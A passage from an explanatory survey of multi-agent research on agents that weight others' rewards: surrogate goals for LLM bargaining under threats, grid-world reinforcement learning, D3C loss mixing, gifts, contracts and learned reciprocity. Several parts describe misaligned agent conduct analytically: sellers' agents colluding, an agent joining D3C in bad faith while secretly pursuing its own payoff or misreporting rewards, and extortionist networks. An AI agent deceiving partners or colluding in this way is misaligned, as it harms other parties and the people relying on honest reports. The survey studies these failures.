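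Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models can respond to threats in this way (*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, 2026). Each of their 101 scenarios paired an ordinary threat with an equally expensive threat to burn money, and the aim was for models to give in to both equally often. Simply instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Further training on examples worked much better, as did a three-step procedure in which the model identified a threat to burn money, rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and responded to that in a separate context.

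The three-step procedure had fewer side effects. When money might burn without anyone making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for further training. The experiment used older models, such as GPT-4, and included no real extortionists who could choose what to threaten.

Extortionists will choose the harmless threat, against the surrogate goal, only if they believe the agent cares about that goal. Baumann notes that the agent has a reason to hide the goal, because revealing it invites threats. If the agent cares equally about both goals, an extortionist has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, and may threaten both goals at once to raise the stakes. The agent could give in less often to threats against people, but this would put those people at greater risk from extortionists who don't know about the surrogate goal.

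The arrangement may also encourage tougher bargaining, because a principal who expects failed negotiations to be harmless risks little by having its agent refuse more often. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects other parties to accept such arrangements only if doing so doesn't lead to higher demands, and is still investigating how an agent could guarantee this.

Surrogate goals are harder to coordinate when several agents care about the same person. Three agents with α = ½ towards Carol would together pay up to $150 to save her from losing $100. If each has a different surrogate goal, a threat against one goal can extract at most $50, so an extortionist may do better by threatening Carol. A shared surrogate goal would solve this, but Baumann points out that each agent might prefer a less common goal that attracts fewer threats.

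## Simulated learners given a fixed weight on others' rewards

Equilibrium calculations assume that agents already understand the game. Agents that learn it by trial and error may reach a different outcome, as the separately trained agents in the concert game did. Researchers have therefore placed learning agents in small simulated worlds, given them a fixed weight on one another's rewards, and observed what they learn to do.

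In reinforcement learning, a program, usually a neural network, observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. It then becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought more reward than expected. Its policy is the rule it has learned for choosing actions. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn in the same world at once, and each usually treats the others as part of its surroundings. The experimenter sets α in advance, so each program learns how to act but can't change how much weight it gives the others' rewards.

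Most of the experiments use two grid worlds in which an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. In Commons Harvest (often just Harvest), apples regrow faster when other apples remain nearby, and a patch with none left never recovers. An agent that eats an apple gets the whole reward but slows regrowth for everyone. In Clean Up, apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough, but cleaning it earns no reward and takes an agent away from the apples. Many versions also let agents fire a beam that takes 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the reward of any agent it hits. Selfish learners typically strip the patches in Commons Harvest and neglect the river in Clean Up.

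### Early experiments

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested their stag hunt result on learning agents. In a simple two-player hunt, giving one agent α = 1 helped almost as much as giving it to both. With five agents, the effect depended on who played with whom. When four agents each played only with a fifth, making only that central agent value the others' rewards could greatly raise the chance that all five would hunt stag. When everyone played with everyone, one such agent had little influence. In another game, a project's success depended on whichever member made the least effort, and the agents coordinated poorly even when all five valued one another's rewards.

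Peysakhovich and Lerer also built a grid world in which a stag chases the nearest agent and hurts anyone who touches it alone. Untrained agents rarely step on the stag together by accident, so they have little chance to learn the value of doing so. Making only one agent value the other's reward therefore had little effect.

The weight on others can also depend on who is doing better. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a dislike of unequal rewards, using a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

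uᵢ = pᵢ − b × (average amount by which others are ahead) − a × (average amount by which others are behind)

Both averages are over all the other agents. The number b measures how much an agent dislikes being behind, and a measures how much it dislikes being ahead. Because rewards arrive at different times, the agents compare running totals that give recent rewards more weight.

With two agents, the formula is equivalent to an α that depends on which agent is ahead. An agent that is ahead has α = a/(1 − a). An agent that is behind has α = −b/(1 + b), which is negative, so it gains when the other loses. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a = 0.4 is enough to stop an agent from defecting on a cooperator, since the 5 it would get is worth only 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 3. But the same agent never cooperates with a defector, because being exploited is now even worse. Unlike an agent with a fixed α, it can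 learn to be trustworthy without becoming exploitable. However, mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

Hughes and colleagues found that the two dislikes help in different games. In Clean Up, dislike of being ahead led agents to clean the river, but only if a large proportion of them had it. In Harvest, a single agent that disliked being behind could protect the apples by using the beam to fine agents that overate, but the group lost a lot of reward to the fines.

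McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether agents should all have the same preferences. They gave each agent a target ratio between its own reward and the others' average reward, expressed as an angle. At 0° the target is for the agent to get all the reward, at 45° for rewards to be equal, and at 90° for the others to get everything. Because each agent maximised its own reward minus a penalty for departing from this ratio, the angle can't be converted into an α. They trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play. Equality in the table runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1.

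| Population | Harvest: total reward | Harvest: equality | Clean Up: total reward | Clean Up: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

When every agent wanted the others to have the reward, a few agents took most of it so that the rest could be generous. The mixed populations avoided this, which McKee and colleagues attribute to the variety of preferences, but the evidence for that explanation is weak. They trained uniform populations only at 0°, 45° and 90°, so a uniform population at 75° might have done as well. In Clean Up, they also found no significant evidence that a wider spread of preferences added to the benefit of a high average.

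*The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022) divided agents into teams. Each agent learned from a mixture of its own reward, its team's average and the whole population's average, so its α could be higher for teammates than for outsiders. Some populations that put part of the weight on personal or team rewards earned over 30% more than populations in which everyone maximised the overall average. Weighting everyone equally would earn the most if agents could find the best joint behaviour, so this result suggests that learners often can't.

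### Measuring how much of its reward an agent can keep

These experiments compared a few settings and did not search for the smallest weight that works. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues estimated that weight for reward exchange. Their measure, the self-interest level s*, is for learning agents the largest share of its own rewards each agent can keep while the group still does as well as it would with a team reward.

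Training starts with one agent, and the experimenters add others one at a time until there are seven, all entirely selfish. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four learned restraint without sharing rewards, but groups of five or more ate everything. The resulting selfish policies are a deliberately difficult starting point. If agents abandon them after they begin sharing rewards, learning probably leads to cooperation from any starting point.

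The experimenters then let the agents exchange rewards, lowering s in stages so that α rises through nine values from 0.05 to 1. They train the agents for 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps at each stage, and repeat the whole process five times with different random starting points. To estimate s*, they find the s with the highest average total reward and compare the other values with it using Dunnett's test, which checks several groups against a single reference group. Their estimate is the largest s whose average total reward is not significantly lower than the highest, with a threshold of p = 0.1.

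| α | Retained share (s) | Commons Harvest: total reward | Clean Up: total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

In Commons Harvest, the agents recovered fully at s = 0.29 but not at 0.33, so s* is at least 0.29 and below 0.33. In Clean Up, s* is at least 0.25 and below 0.29. The necessary α is therefore between 1/3 and 0.4 in Commons Harvest and between 0.4 and 0.5 in Clean Up. The difference between the two worlds is uncertain because the p-value for s = 0.29 in Clean Up was 0.06, and the more common threshold of 0.05 would have given both worlds the same estimate.

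As in the theory, the requirement looks much larger when stated as a contract. An agent with s = 0.29 gives away 71% of its reward and receives about 12% of what each of the other six agents earns.

In Willis and colleagues' Clean Up experiments, before the agents exchanged rewards, three of them cleaned the river at the start of an episode, left as soon as apples appeared, and returned only after pollution had stopped the apples growing. With reward exchange, one agent cleaned full-time. It ate no apples but received a share of the other agents' rewards. If the same α had come from built-in concern for others, the cleaner would have received none of those rewards.

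The amount of sharing needed also depends on where learning starts. When training began with agents that knew the world but had never met another agent, an s slightly above s* also led to cooperation, though more slowly. This fits the theory of games with several equilibria, where avoiding a bad equilibrium can take less concern for others than escaping one.

### A dilemma that wasn't one

Willis and colleagues tried the same method on a third world, Externality Mushrooms, which has five agents and four kinds of mushroom. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, split equally among all five agents, so the eater gets only 0.4. A blue one gives 3, split among the other four agents, and an orange one destroys red mushrooms. Exchanging rewards didn't help, even though this looks like a social dilemma, since red mushrooms give the eater the most but give the group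 less than green or blue ones. The group's total reward fell slightly as agents kept less of their own rewards.

The explanation is that eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats green mushrooms will later get 0.4 each time another agent eats one of the new ones, so they are a good choice even for a selfish agent. Agents learned this if they started alone and gained companions gradually, because a green mushroom gives its eater a larger reward in a small group. Selfish agents that started in the full group ate almost only red mushrooms and got little reward, although each would have gained by switching to green ones.

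To check whether this was a social dilemma, the experimenters mixed the two kinds of agent in different proportions. In a social dilemma, each additional cooperator must raise the group's total, but here the total was highest with one red-eater among four cooperators. An experimenter who had trained only the full group might have blamed the low rewards on selfishness, when the agents had only failed to discover a delayed benefit. Low cooperation among learning agents therefore does not prove that their interests conflict.

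### Putting fairness into the objective

The fairness-based objective of Xu and colleagues adds α times the logarithms of the others' payoffs to the logarithm of an agent's own. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium when

α ≥ log(T/R) / log(R/S)

Logarithms require positive payoffs, so we can't use the standard S = 0. With T = 6, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 1, the threshold weight is log(1.5)/log(4), or about 0.29, compared with 2/3 for the plain weighted sum. The threshold is lower with logarithms because they measure proportional changes, and defecting on a cooperator raises the defector's payoff by half but cuts the cooperator's to a quarter.

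The same method shows when an agent will cooperate with a defector. It does so once α passes log(P/S)/log(T/P), or 0.63, compared with 0.25 for the plain sum:

| | Plain sum | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| α needed to cooperate with a cooperator | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| α needed to cooperate with a defector | 0.25 | 0.63 |

At α = ½, an agent that uses the plain sum defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors, while an agent that uses logarithms cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. The second agent's behavior is much safer for its owner, but it depends on where we set zero on the payoff scale. Adding 10 to every payoff leaves the plain-sum thresholds unchanged but moves the logarithmic ones to 0.55 and 0.30, so at α = ½ both agents behave like the first.

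Xu and colleagues then trained seven agents in Clean Up. With α = 1, agents using the fair objective ate about 120 apples per episode and shared them fairly evenly. Agents using the plain sum ate about 40, and only two of them learned to harvest. When Xu and colleagues varied α in the fair objective, their more stable algorithm did best at 0.7 and worst at 1. They acknowledge that apples regrew too quickly for seven agents to make them scarce. Training also lasted only 300,000 steps, compared with 18 million per stage in the work on self-interest levels, so the plain-sum agents might have caught up with more training.

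An earlier objective, from Wei, Ogura and colleagues' *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2022), also combines concern for the other agent's reward with fairness. It gives each of two agents an α that depends on how much reward each can expect. With the paper's Clean Up settings, α works out to about 2.3 when the two expect equal rewards and about 1 when the partner expects three times as much. In a harder version of Clean Up, where half of cleaning attempts failed, both agents learned to clean in nine out of ten runs. With a team reward, one agent did all the cleaning in every run, and the total reward was about 42% lower.

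Wei and colleagues also varied the two parts of the objective separately. More concern for the other agent increased total cleaning. With a stronger preference for fairness, the agents did about the same amount of cleaning in total but divided it more evenly. When concern was extremely strong, both the work and the rewards became much less equal.

### Caring about rewards an agent can't see

These objectives all require agents to know one another's rewards. A simulation can supply these rewards, but a self-driving car has no direct access to the rewards of a rival company's car. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) had each agent learn to predict its own reward from what it saw and did, then apply the same predictor to what the others saw and did. An agent that has eaten apples can then estimate how much reward another agent gets from eating one. The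 agents still had access to the others' observations and actions during training.

One of the tests, Escape Room, gives five agents a door and a lever. If at least three pull the lever together, each losing 1 point of reward, every agent at the door gets 10. The best possible total is 17. Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever, while the best agents with estimated rewards reached 17, as did agents that saw the true rewards. However, the same individuals pulled the lever and lost reward every time.

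In Clean Up, agents with simple concern for the others' true rewards produced the most apples, about 1,530 per episode for five agents. But the group split into eaters and cleaners. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Agents that disliked inequality and used estimated rewards produced about 12% less, but each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. These agents also estimated what the others were about to earn. Without this estimate, an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, even if the cleaner will soon have apples too. Agents that saw the true rewards and strongly disliked being ahead stopped eating altogether.

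Dislike of being behind was more destructive. In Commons Harvest, inequality-averse agents that saw the true rewards either nearly stopped harvesting or fired their beams at one another, and ended with an average total of −1,935. An agent with a negative α can improve its objective by hurting whoever is ahead.

Estimating rewards worked less well when agents could see only part of the map. The inequality-averse agents stopped cooperating because they misjudged what the others were about to earn, while agents with simple concern kept cooperating. Mohamed and colleagues also made two of the five agents in Clean Up value apples twice as much as the others did. No method gave those two more apples, even when agents saw the true rewards.

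### Why equal concern can be hard to learn

A learning agent has to work out which of its actions raised or lowered its reward. This problem, called credit assignment, becomes harder when much of the reward comes from what others do. Suppose the rewards of seven agents vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The combined reward that an agent learns from then has a variance of 1 + 6α², which is about 2 at α = 0.4 and 7 at α = 1. An agent with α = 1 therefore needs about 3.6 times as much experience as one with α = 0.4 to notice that a new way of picking apples raises its own reward.

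But partial concern makes actions that help only others harder to learn. An agent with α = 0.4 counts only 40% of the benefit, so it needs about 1.75 times as much experience as an agent with α = 1 to notice that its cleaning helps. Because partial concern makes harvesting easier to learn and cleaning harder, the best α for learning depends on which skill is limiting the group.

An agent with a team reward may also learn to do nothing useful, because it is rewarded for the others' work. Xu and colleagues saw this "lazy agent" problem in their plain-sum group, where some agents neither harvested nor cleaned. Specialisation can look similar, but it isn't necessarily wasteful. A group may need a full-time cleaner, although someone still has to decide whether the cleaner gets a share of the apples.

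Evidence is mixed on whether equal concern lowers a group's total reward. It did in the experiments by Radke, Xu and their colleagues. But in the work on self-interest levels, raising α above the threshold made no significant difference to the total, and in Clean Up, Mohamed and colleagues got their highest total from agents with simple concern for others. Strong concern more consistently produces unequal rewards.

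The clearest case of a credit assignment failure comes from a task with almost no conflict of interest. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards gave two agents one door each and a single key to share. An agent gets a reward of 0.5 for opening its own door, and both get a further 1 if both doors open. Whoever finds the key first should use it and then drop it for the other. An agent loses nothing by dropping the key after using it, but an agent that later finds the key can't tell whether the other has dropped it or never had it.

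Malenfant and Richards tested nine learning algorithms, including several designed for teams. All of them opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Some dropped the key so rarely that even the individual rewards collapsed. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open didn't help. When the agents could also see their own last action, one of the simplest algorithms learned to share the key, though unreliably, while the more elaborate ones still failed. A correction to the learning rule made the simple algorithm succeed more consistently. Raising α would not have addressed the problem, because the agents already shared the larger reward but had not learned that dropping the key led to it.

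Adding others' rewards to an agent's own can also make the learning algorithm fail. In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, Pant and Yu (2026) trained 16 algorithms on 20 games, with and without partners' payoffs in each agent's reward. In a six-agent game based on the Apache open-source software project, three algorithms produced undefined results in every run when the reward included partners' payoffs. When agents counted only their own payoffs, this happened in 4 of 39 runs. Other algorithms were stable in both cases. Pant and Yu have not established whether the cause is the link between agents, the noisier rewards or the larger numbers.

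### Groups that learn together

In most of these experiments, every agent puts the same weight on others' rewards and learns alongside agents of the same kind. The results are therefore most useful to a designer who controls the whole group, such as a company with a fleet of warehouse robots. They show less about how an agent that values others' rewards would fare among unfamiliar agents, which might exploit it.

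Willis and colleagues tested this in their work on self-interest levels. After training, they mixed selfish and cooperative policies in different proportions and measured what each earned before any exchange of rewards. In Commons Harvest, an agent earned more with the selfish policy however many of the others cooperated. Reward exchange would make a selfish newcomer hand over much of what it takes, but only if the newcomer had agreed to the exchange. In Clean Up, at least two agents have to clean at the same time to reduce pollution, so a single cooperative agent achieves little. None of the agents kept learning during the test, so it doesn't show whether the cooperators would eventually have defended themselves.

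Experimenters also usually choose the weight after trying several in the same world, which a designer may not be able to do. Even a weight chosen this way can fail. In Escape Room, Mohamed and colleagues chose a low weight for one kind of agent because it was enough in three trial runs, but in eight new runs those agents reached only about half of the best possible total.

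## Simulated learners that set or trade their own weight on others

When companies build agents separately, no experimenter chooses α for all of them. Each company wants its own agent to do well and may see no reason to make it value the other agents' payoffs. Researchers have therefore built agents that start out selfish, or nearly so. Some of these agents adjust or trade their weight on others' payoffs as they learn, while the rest keep selfish rewards but learn to reciprocate.

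### Why a selfish owner might want a caring agent

Economists have asked a similar question about people, using models in which natural selection acts on preferences. People in these models may care about others, but only their own payoffs determine how common their preferences become. Concern for others can therefore spread only if those who have it get higher payoffs themselves.

Helmut Bester and Werner Güth showed in 1998 that this can happen when one person's effort makes another's more worthwhile. Suppose two partners put in efforts x and y. The first gets a payoff of x(10 + ⅔y − x), and the second gets the same with x and y exchanged. If each knows how much the other cares, their equilibrium payoffs are:

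| First partner | Second partner | First partner's payoff | Second partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 56 | 56 |
| α = ½ | Selfish | 57 | 64 |
| α = ½ | α = ½ | 67 | 67 |

A caring partner works harder, and the other partner responds by working harder too. In a selfish population, a newcomer with α = ½ gets a payoff of 57 while everyone else gets 56, so concern for others spreads. In a population where everyone has α = ½, a selfish newcomer gets 64 while the others get 67, so concern persists.

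This works only because the partners can see each other's preferences. If selfish people can't tell that they have met someone with α = ½, they don't work harder, and the caring partner gets 55. The result also depends on the game. If we replace ⅔ with −⅔, so that more effort from one partner makes the other want to do less, the same calculation favours spite, with α = −¼.

Alger and Weibull (2013) studied how selection acts on hidden preferences. It favours selfishness when people meet at random, but when people tend to meet others of their own type, it favours the moralists described earlier, who ask what would happen if the other person acted as they do. For example, if a rare type meets its own kind a quarter of the time, the favoured degree of morality is κ = ¼.

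Salahshour and Couzin find that altruistic preferences can evolve and sustain cooperation in every class of two-player, two-strategy game, but they too assume that each player knows the other's α. This is a strong assumption for people, who can fake kindness, but it may be easier to satisfy with software. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) argues that openly choosing a moral AI is a commitment in itself, because the program that sends the signal also carries out the behaviour. But an owner could gain by secretly switching to a selfish agent, so the commitment works only if each side can check which program it is facing.

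### How D3C adjusts the mixture

Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, let agents find their own weights during training. The name stands for "decentralized, differentiable, dynamic compromise". Each agent splits its loss into shares that add up to one, keeps one share and assigns the rest to other agents. A mixing matrix records the shares, with one row for each agent. The first column below is an example from the paper, and the other two complete it:

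| | Share counted by agent 1 | Share counted by agent 2 | Share counted by agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1's loss** | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Agent 2's loss** | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **Agent 3's loss** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each agent minimises the mixture in its own column. Agent 1 therefore has α = 0.3/0.9 = ⅓ towards agent 2 and α = 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 towards agent 3. Because every row adds up to one, the mixed losses have the same total as the original losses, so the agents can't lower the total just by redefining their losses.

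An agent controls its row, which sets how much the others count its losses, but has only partial control over its column, which sets how much it counts theirs. Gemp and colleagues compare passing on a loss to stealing, because the recipient can't refuse. They also tried the reverse, letting each agent choose which losses to take on, but this made little progress in the prisoner's dilemma.

Every agent starts by keeping 99% of its own loss. The aim from then on is to lower the price of anarchy, which compares the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome. Computing it exactly is impractical in most games, so each agent considers only the short path from the group's current strategies to its next ones. On that path, the price of anarchy has an upper bound that in simplified form is

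1 + step size × (the fastest proportional rise in any agent's mixed loss, or 0 if none is rising)

An agent that keeps improving its own strategy should see its loss fall. If the loss rises anyway, other agents' changes must be hurting it, which is a sign of conflict. The agent can therefore keep its current mixture of its own and others' losses while its own loss is falling, and change the mixture when its own loss rises.

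In the larger simulated worlds, an agent applies the rule by trial and error. It changes its mixture slightly at random and keeps the change for a few training steps. If its reward drops, it moves the mixture in the opposite direction. OpenAI had previously set such a mixture by hand for its team of five agents in the video game Dota 2. According to the formula Gemp and colleagues report, α rose from about 0.08 to 1 during training.

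### What D3C achieved

The clearest test was a road network with Braess's paradox. Four drivers travel from S to E through either A or B. The roads from S to A and from B to E each take 10 minutes per driver using them, and the other two roads always take 45 minutes. If two drivers go each way, every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. If an instant shortcut from A to B is added, each driver has an incentive to use both of the roads that slow with traffic, and every trip then takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes.

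A fixed weight would have to be fairly large to prevent this. The even split is an equilibrium only if α is at least 0.75, because a driver who switches to the shortcut saves 15 minutes and adds 10 minutes to each of two others' commutes. Selfish learners settled at 80 minutes, while D3C brought the average close to 65 without anyone choosing α in advance. D3C also shortened the average commute on 1,000 randomly generated networks with the same paradox.

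Gemp and colleagues also built a prisoner's dilemma for ten agents, each of which chooses how far to cooperate with each of the others. D3C found the best joint strategy in 1,000 runs, though selfish play in this game raises the total loss only 11% above the minimum (a price of anarchy of 10/9). The paper reports a price of anarchy of 10 for another version, but that version's loss functions give 10/9 again. D3C also solved the two-agent version, which is harder, with a price of anarchy of 2.

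The results in three larger worlds were also positive:

- In a chase around a table, a predator pursues two agents, and one can escape only if the other pays a small cost to move out of the way. D3C agents came close to the highest possible total reward.
- In Coins, an agent gets 1 for any coin it collects, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2. A fixed α of ½ would remove the temptation. D3C agents came close to the cooperative total, but sometimes went back to taking each other's coins for a while before cooperating again.
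- In Clean Up, D3C raised both the total reward and individual rewards compared with selfish learning. When five agents shared a team reward, two always cleaned while the other three ate. D3C agents took turns, and all of them ended with a positive reward.

D3C can also train agents to value the payoffs of only part of their group. In a simulated election between two parties of two candidates each, candidates began by attacking their own running mates. After training, each candidate had an α of about 1 towards its running mate and less than 0.1 towards its opponents. This ended the infighting, but the parties still competed with each other. Two sellers who learned to value each other's payoffs and almost no one else's would be colluding.

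### What D3C does not guarantee

D3C guarantees only that the total loss is conserved. Gemp and colleagues also want it to lead to the best outcome, be worth joining and leave agents in an equilibrium, but they cite a theorem that no scheme can guarantee all four properties at once. They support the other three with design choices, narrower proofs and experiments, most of which use games where all agents are in similar positions. An owner whose agent has more to lose than the others therefore has little assurance that it will benefit from joining.

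Because agents consider only small steps, they can also get stuck. In one of the paper's examples, two agents already have α = 1, but 3/7 of random starting points lead them to an outcome with a quarter less reward than the best one.

*Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* (Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) examines which outcomes such mixtures can reach. If mixing conserves the total loss, two agents' α values towards each other must either both be at most 1 or both be at least 1. In the two-agent dilemma, mixing therefore can't lead one agent to cooperate more than halfway and the other less than halfway, unless the agents are allowed to ignore part of their losses. Mixing has no effect if all agents already minimise the same loss. In a simple game of pure conflict, no loss-conserving mixture moves the players towards the equilibrium.

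### Gifts, payments and contracts

Agents can influence one another without changing their objectives permanently. The simplest way is to let them give away reward. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, added a gift of 10 to a stag hunt. Each of the two agents gets 2 if they hunt together and 1 for foraging, while an agent that hunts alone suffers a penalty. In a single encounter, a gift costs the giver 10 and brings nothing in return, so fully trained agents stop giving. Gifts made early in training can still change which equilibrium the agents reach:

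| Payoff for hunting alone | Runs ending in joint hunting, without gifts | Runs ending in joint hunting, with gifts |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Wang and colleagues think that gifts help by offsetting the risk of hunting alone, and slightly hurt in the mildest game because the extra actions make exploration harder. Even with gifts, most runs ended in foraging. Wang and colleagues also prove that gifts add no equilibria to a game that agents play once, so gifts can't make cooperation stable in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

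A reward that one agent gives another can be more effective if it depends on what the recipient does. Ordinary reinforcement learning rarely finds such rewards, because the recipient changes its behaviour only after many updates, often long after the episode in which it was given the reward. Yang, Li and colleagues address this in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020). Each agent has a separate incentive function that sets how much reward it gives the others based on what they do. After the recipients have learned from these rewards, the agent adjusts the function according to how its own reward has changed.

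Yang and colleagues prove that two such agents converge to mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma where defecting always raises an agent's own payoff by 1 and lowers its partner's by 2. A reward of between 1 and 2 for cooperating therefore leaves both giver and receiver better off. Gemp and colleagues object that the method does not explain where these rewards come from. Rewards count against the giver when it adjusts its incentive function, but nothing ensures that the amounts given and received balance.

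Agents could also trade shares in their future rewards. Kölle, Matheis and colleagues reported in 2023 that such a market encouraged cooperation among separately trained agents. The trades may have to be large, since two agents in the standard dilemma need to swap 40% of their payoffs.

A binding contract can achieve the same result with smaller transfers. If both players agree that anyone who defects on a cooperator must pay the cooperator 3, then defecting on a cooperator gives 2 instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector gives 3 instead of 0, so cooperation is always the better choice. If both cooperate, nobody pays. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2022 that if agents can choose from a wide enough range of contracts and observe everything relevant, every equilibrium has the highest possible total reward. Some authority must enforce the contracts.

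### Changing the learning step

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, leave rewards alone and change how agents learn from them. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to an agent's policy would alter a loss fastest. In their method, altruistic gradient adjustment (AgA), each agent follows

gradient of the group's loss + λ × (gradient of its own loss + a correction)

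The correction depends on how the group's gradient changes. If λ has the right sign, the correction helps pull the agents towards stable solutions for the group and away from unstable ones. Without the correction, λ = 1 is equivalent to α = ½.

In a two-player example, selfish learners got stuck at a poor outcome. Learners that followed only the group's gradient reached the best total in 65 steps, but the first player's reward rose and fell sharply. AgA took 100 steps but kept the first player's reward high throughout. The difference matters if an owner can withdraw an agent that does badly during training. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) extends the approach to make outcomes fairer.

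### Learning to reciprocate with selfish rewards

Agents that meet repeatedly may not need any concern for others to cooperate. In 2020 Bowen Baker trained agents that had randomly drawn weights on one another's rewards and were uncertain what those weights were. The agents learned to reciprocate, including in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Later work suggests that a variety of partners can be enough for cooperation, even if every learning agent puts no weight on others' rewards (α = 0).

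In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each network played half of its games against another learning network. In the other half, it played a simple program with a fixed, randomly chosen probability of cooperating after each possible result of the previous round. The networks had to infer from the moves alone which kind of partner they faced.

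The learning networks came to cooperate with one another. When Weis and colleagues removed the simple programs, or told each network whom it was facing, the networks ended up defecting. Further experiments suggest an explanation:

1. A network that meets many unfamiliar partners learns to adapt its play during a game.
2. This makes it vulnerable to extortion. A second network can reward it for cooperating just enough to keep it cooperating, while defecting some of the time. One such extortionist earned about 1.25 a round, although mutual cooperation would have given each player 1.
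3. When two extortionists meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and further training reinforces this.

A network that knows its partner's identity from the start has less need to adapt during the game, so its partner has less chance to influence it. In the last step, some pairs of extortionists returned to mutual defection under one of the two learning algorithms that Weis and colleagues tested. This training does not need built-in assumptions about how a partner learns, unlike earlier methods such as LOLA and Advantage Alignment.

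These networks learn the most profitable response to each fixed partner, so they learn to defect every time against one that always cooperates.

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, combine reciprocity with a form of concern. Their agent never sees its partner's reward, but estimates it by valuing the situation as if the two had swapped places. It learns a cooperative policy by adding this estimate to its own expected reward and a hostile policy by subtracting it, so it has both a positive and a negative α available.

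The agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of how much payoff it loses when its partner doesn't cooperate. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a set number of rounds, then tries cooperation again. Morri and colleagues paired it with a selfish learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3. Without the switch, the caring agent averaged 0.7 and the selfish one 3.7. With the switch, their combined payoff averaged 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for a pair of selfish learners.

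Punishment was less useful in a small version of Clean Up, where both agents have to learn to coordinate. The average total was 14 for two selfish learners, 18 with an agent that always used the cooperative policy and 16 with one that could switch. These averages come from only five runs, which varied a lot.

### Unconditional defectors and what agents need to know

An agent that always defects is a hard test for these methods, because payments and punishments can't change its behaviour. The most an agent can do is avoid being exploited. Most of the entries in the last column follow from how each method works, and nobody in these studies tested them directly:

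| Method | What an agent needs to observe | Response to an agent that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| D3C | other agents' rewards | defects if the defector passes on none of its losses |
| Gifts | only its own reward, including gifts received | defects in a single encounter |
| Learned payments | others' actions, observations and rewards, or good estimates of them | learns to defect if the other pays nothing |
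| Contracts | whatever conduct the contract covers | has no protection unless the defector signs |
| AgA | how its policy affects the group's total loss | may keep cooperating |
| Inferring the partner | the moves and its own reward | mostly defects |
| Place-swapping with a switch | the state of the game, both agents' moves and its own reward | defects for spells, then tries cooperating again |

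Weis and colleagues have the most direct evidence, because their networks mostly defected against fixed partners that did not reciprocate. Morri and colleagues' selfish opponent could learn, and it learned to cooperate. A fixed defector would keep exploiting the trial periods. An agent that cooperated for two rounds and then defected for eight would average 0.8 in their prisoner's dilemma, compared with 1 for constant defection. AgA offers less protection, because with λ = 1 and no correction, an agent would have α = ½, which is enough to keep it cooperating with a defector in the standard dilemma.

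In their work on D3C, Gemp and colleagues prove that cooperators do better than selfish agents in their ten-agent dilemma. If five agents always defect, each defector's loss is 9.8 and each D3C agent's is 8.2, compared with 9 if everyone defects. This result depends on two features of the game that are absent when agents pollute a shared river: cooperators can defect on the defectors while cooperating with one another, and defectors do worse when others cooperate.

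A defector could do more damage by joining D3C in bad faith. Suppose B adds half of its payoff to A's objective, which also includes all of A's own payoff, but B secretly pursues only its own payoff. A then has α = ½ and cooperates while B defects. If the mixing changes only the agents' objectives and not the rewards they receive, B gets 5 and A gets 0. B could also gain by misreporting its rewards. Agents that rely only on the moves they see avoid both problems, but so far they have done so only in two-player games, where it is clear who defected and whom to punish.

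## Experiments with language models

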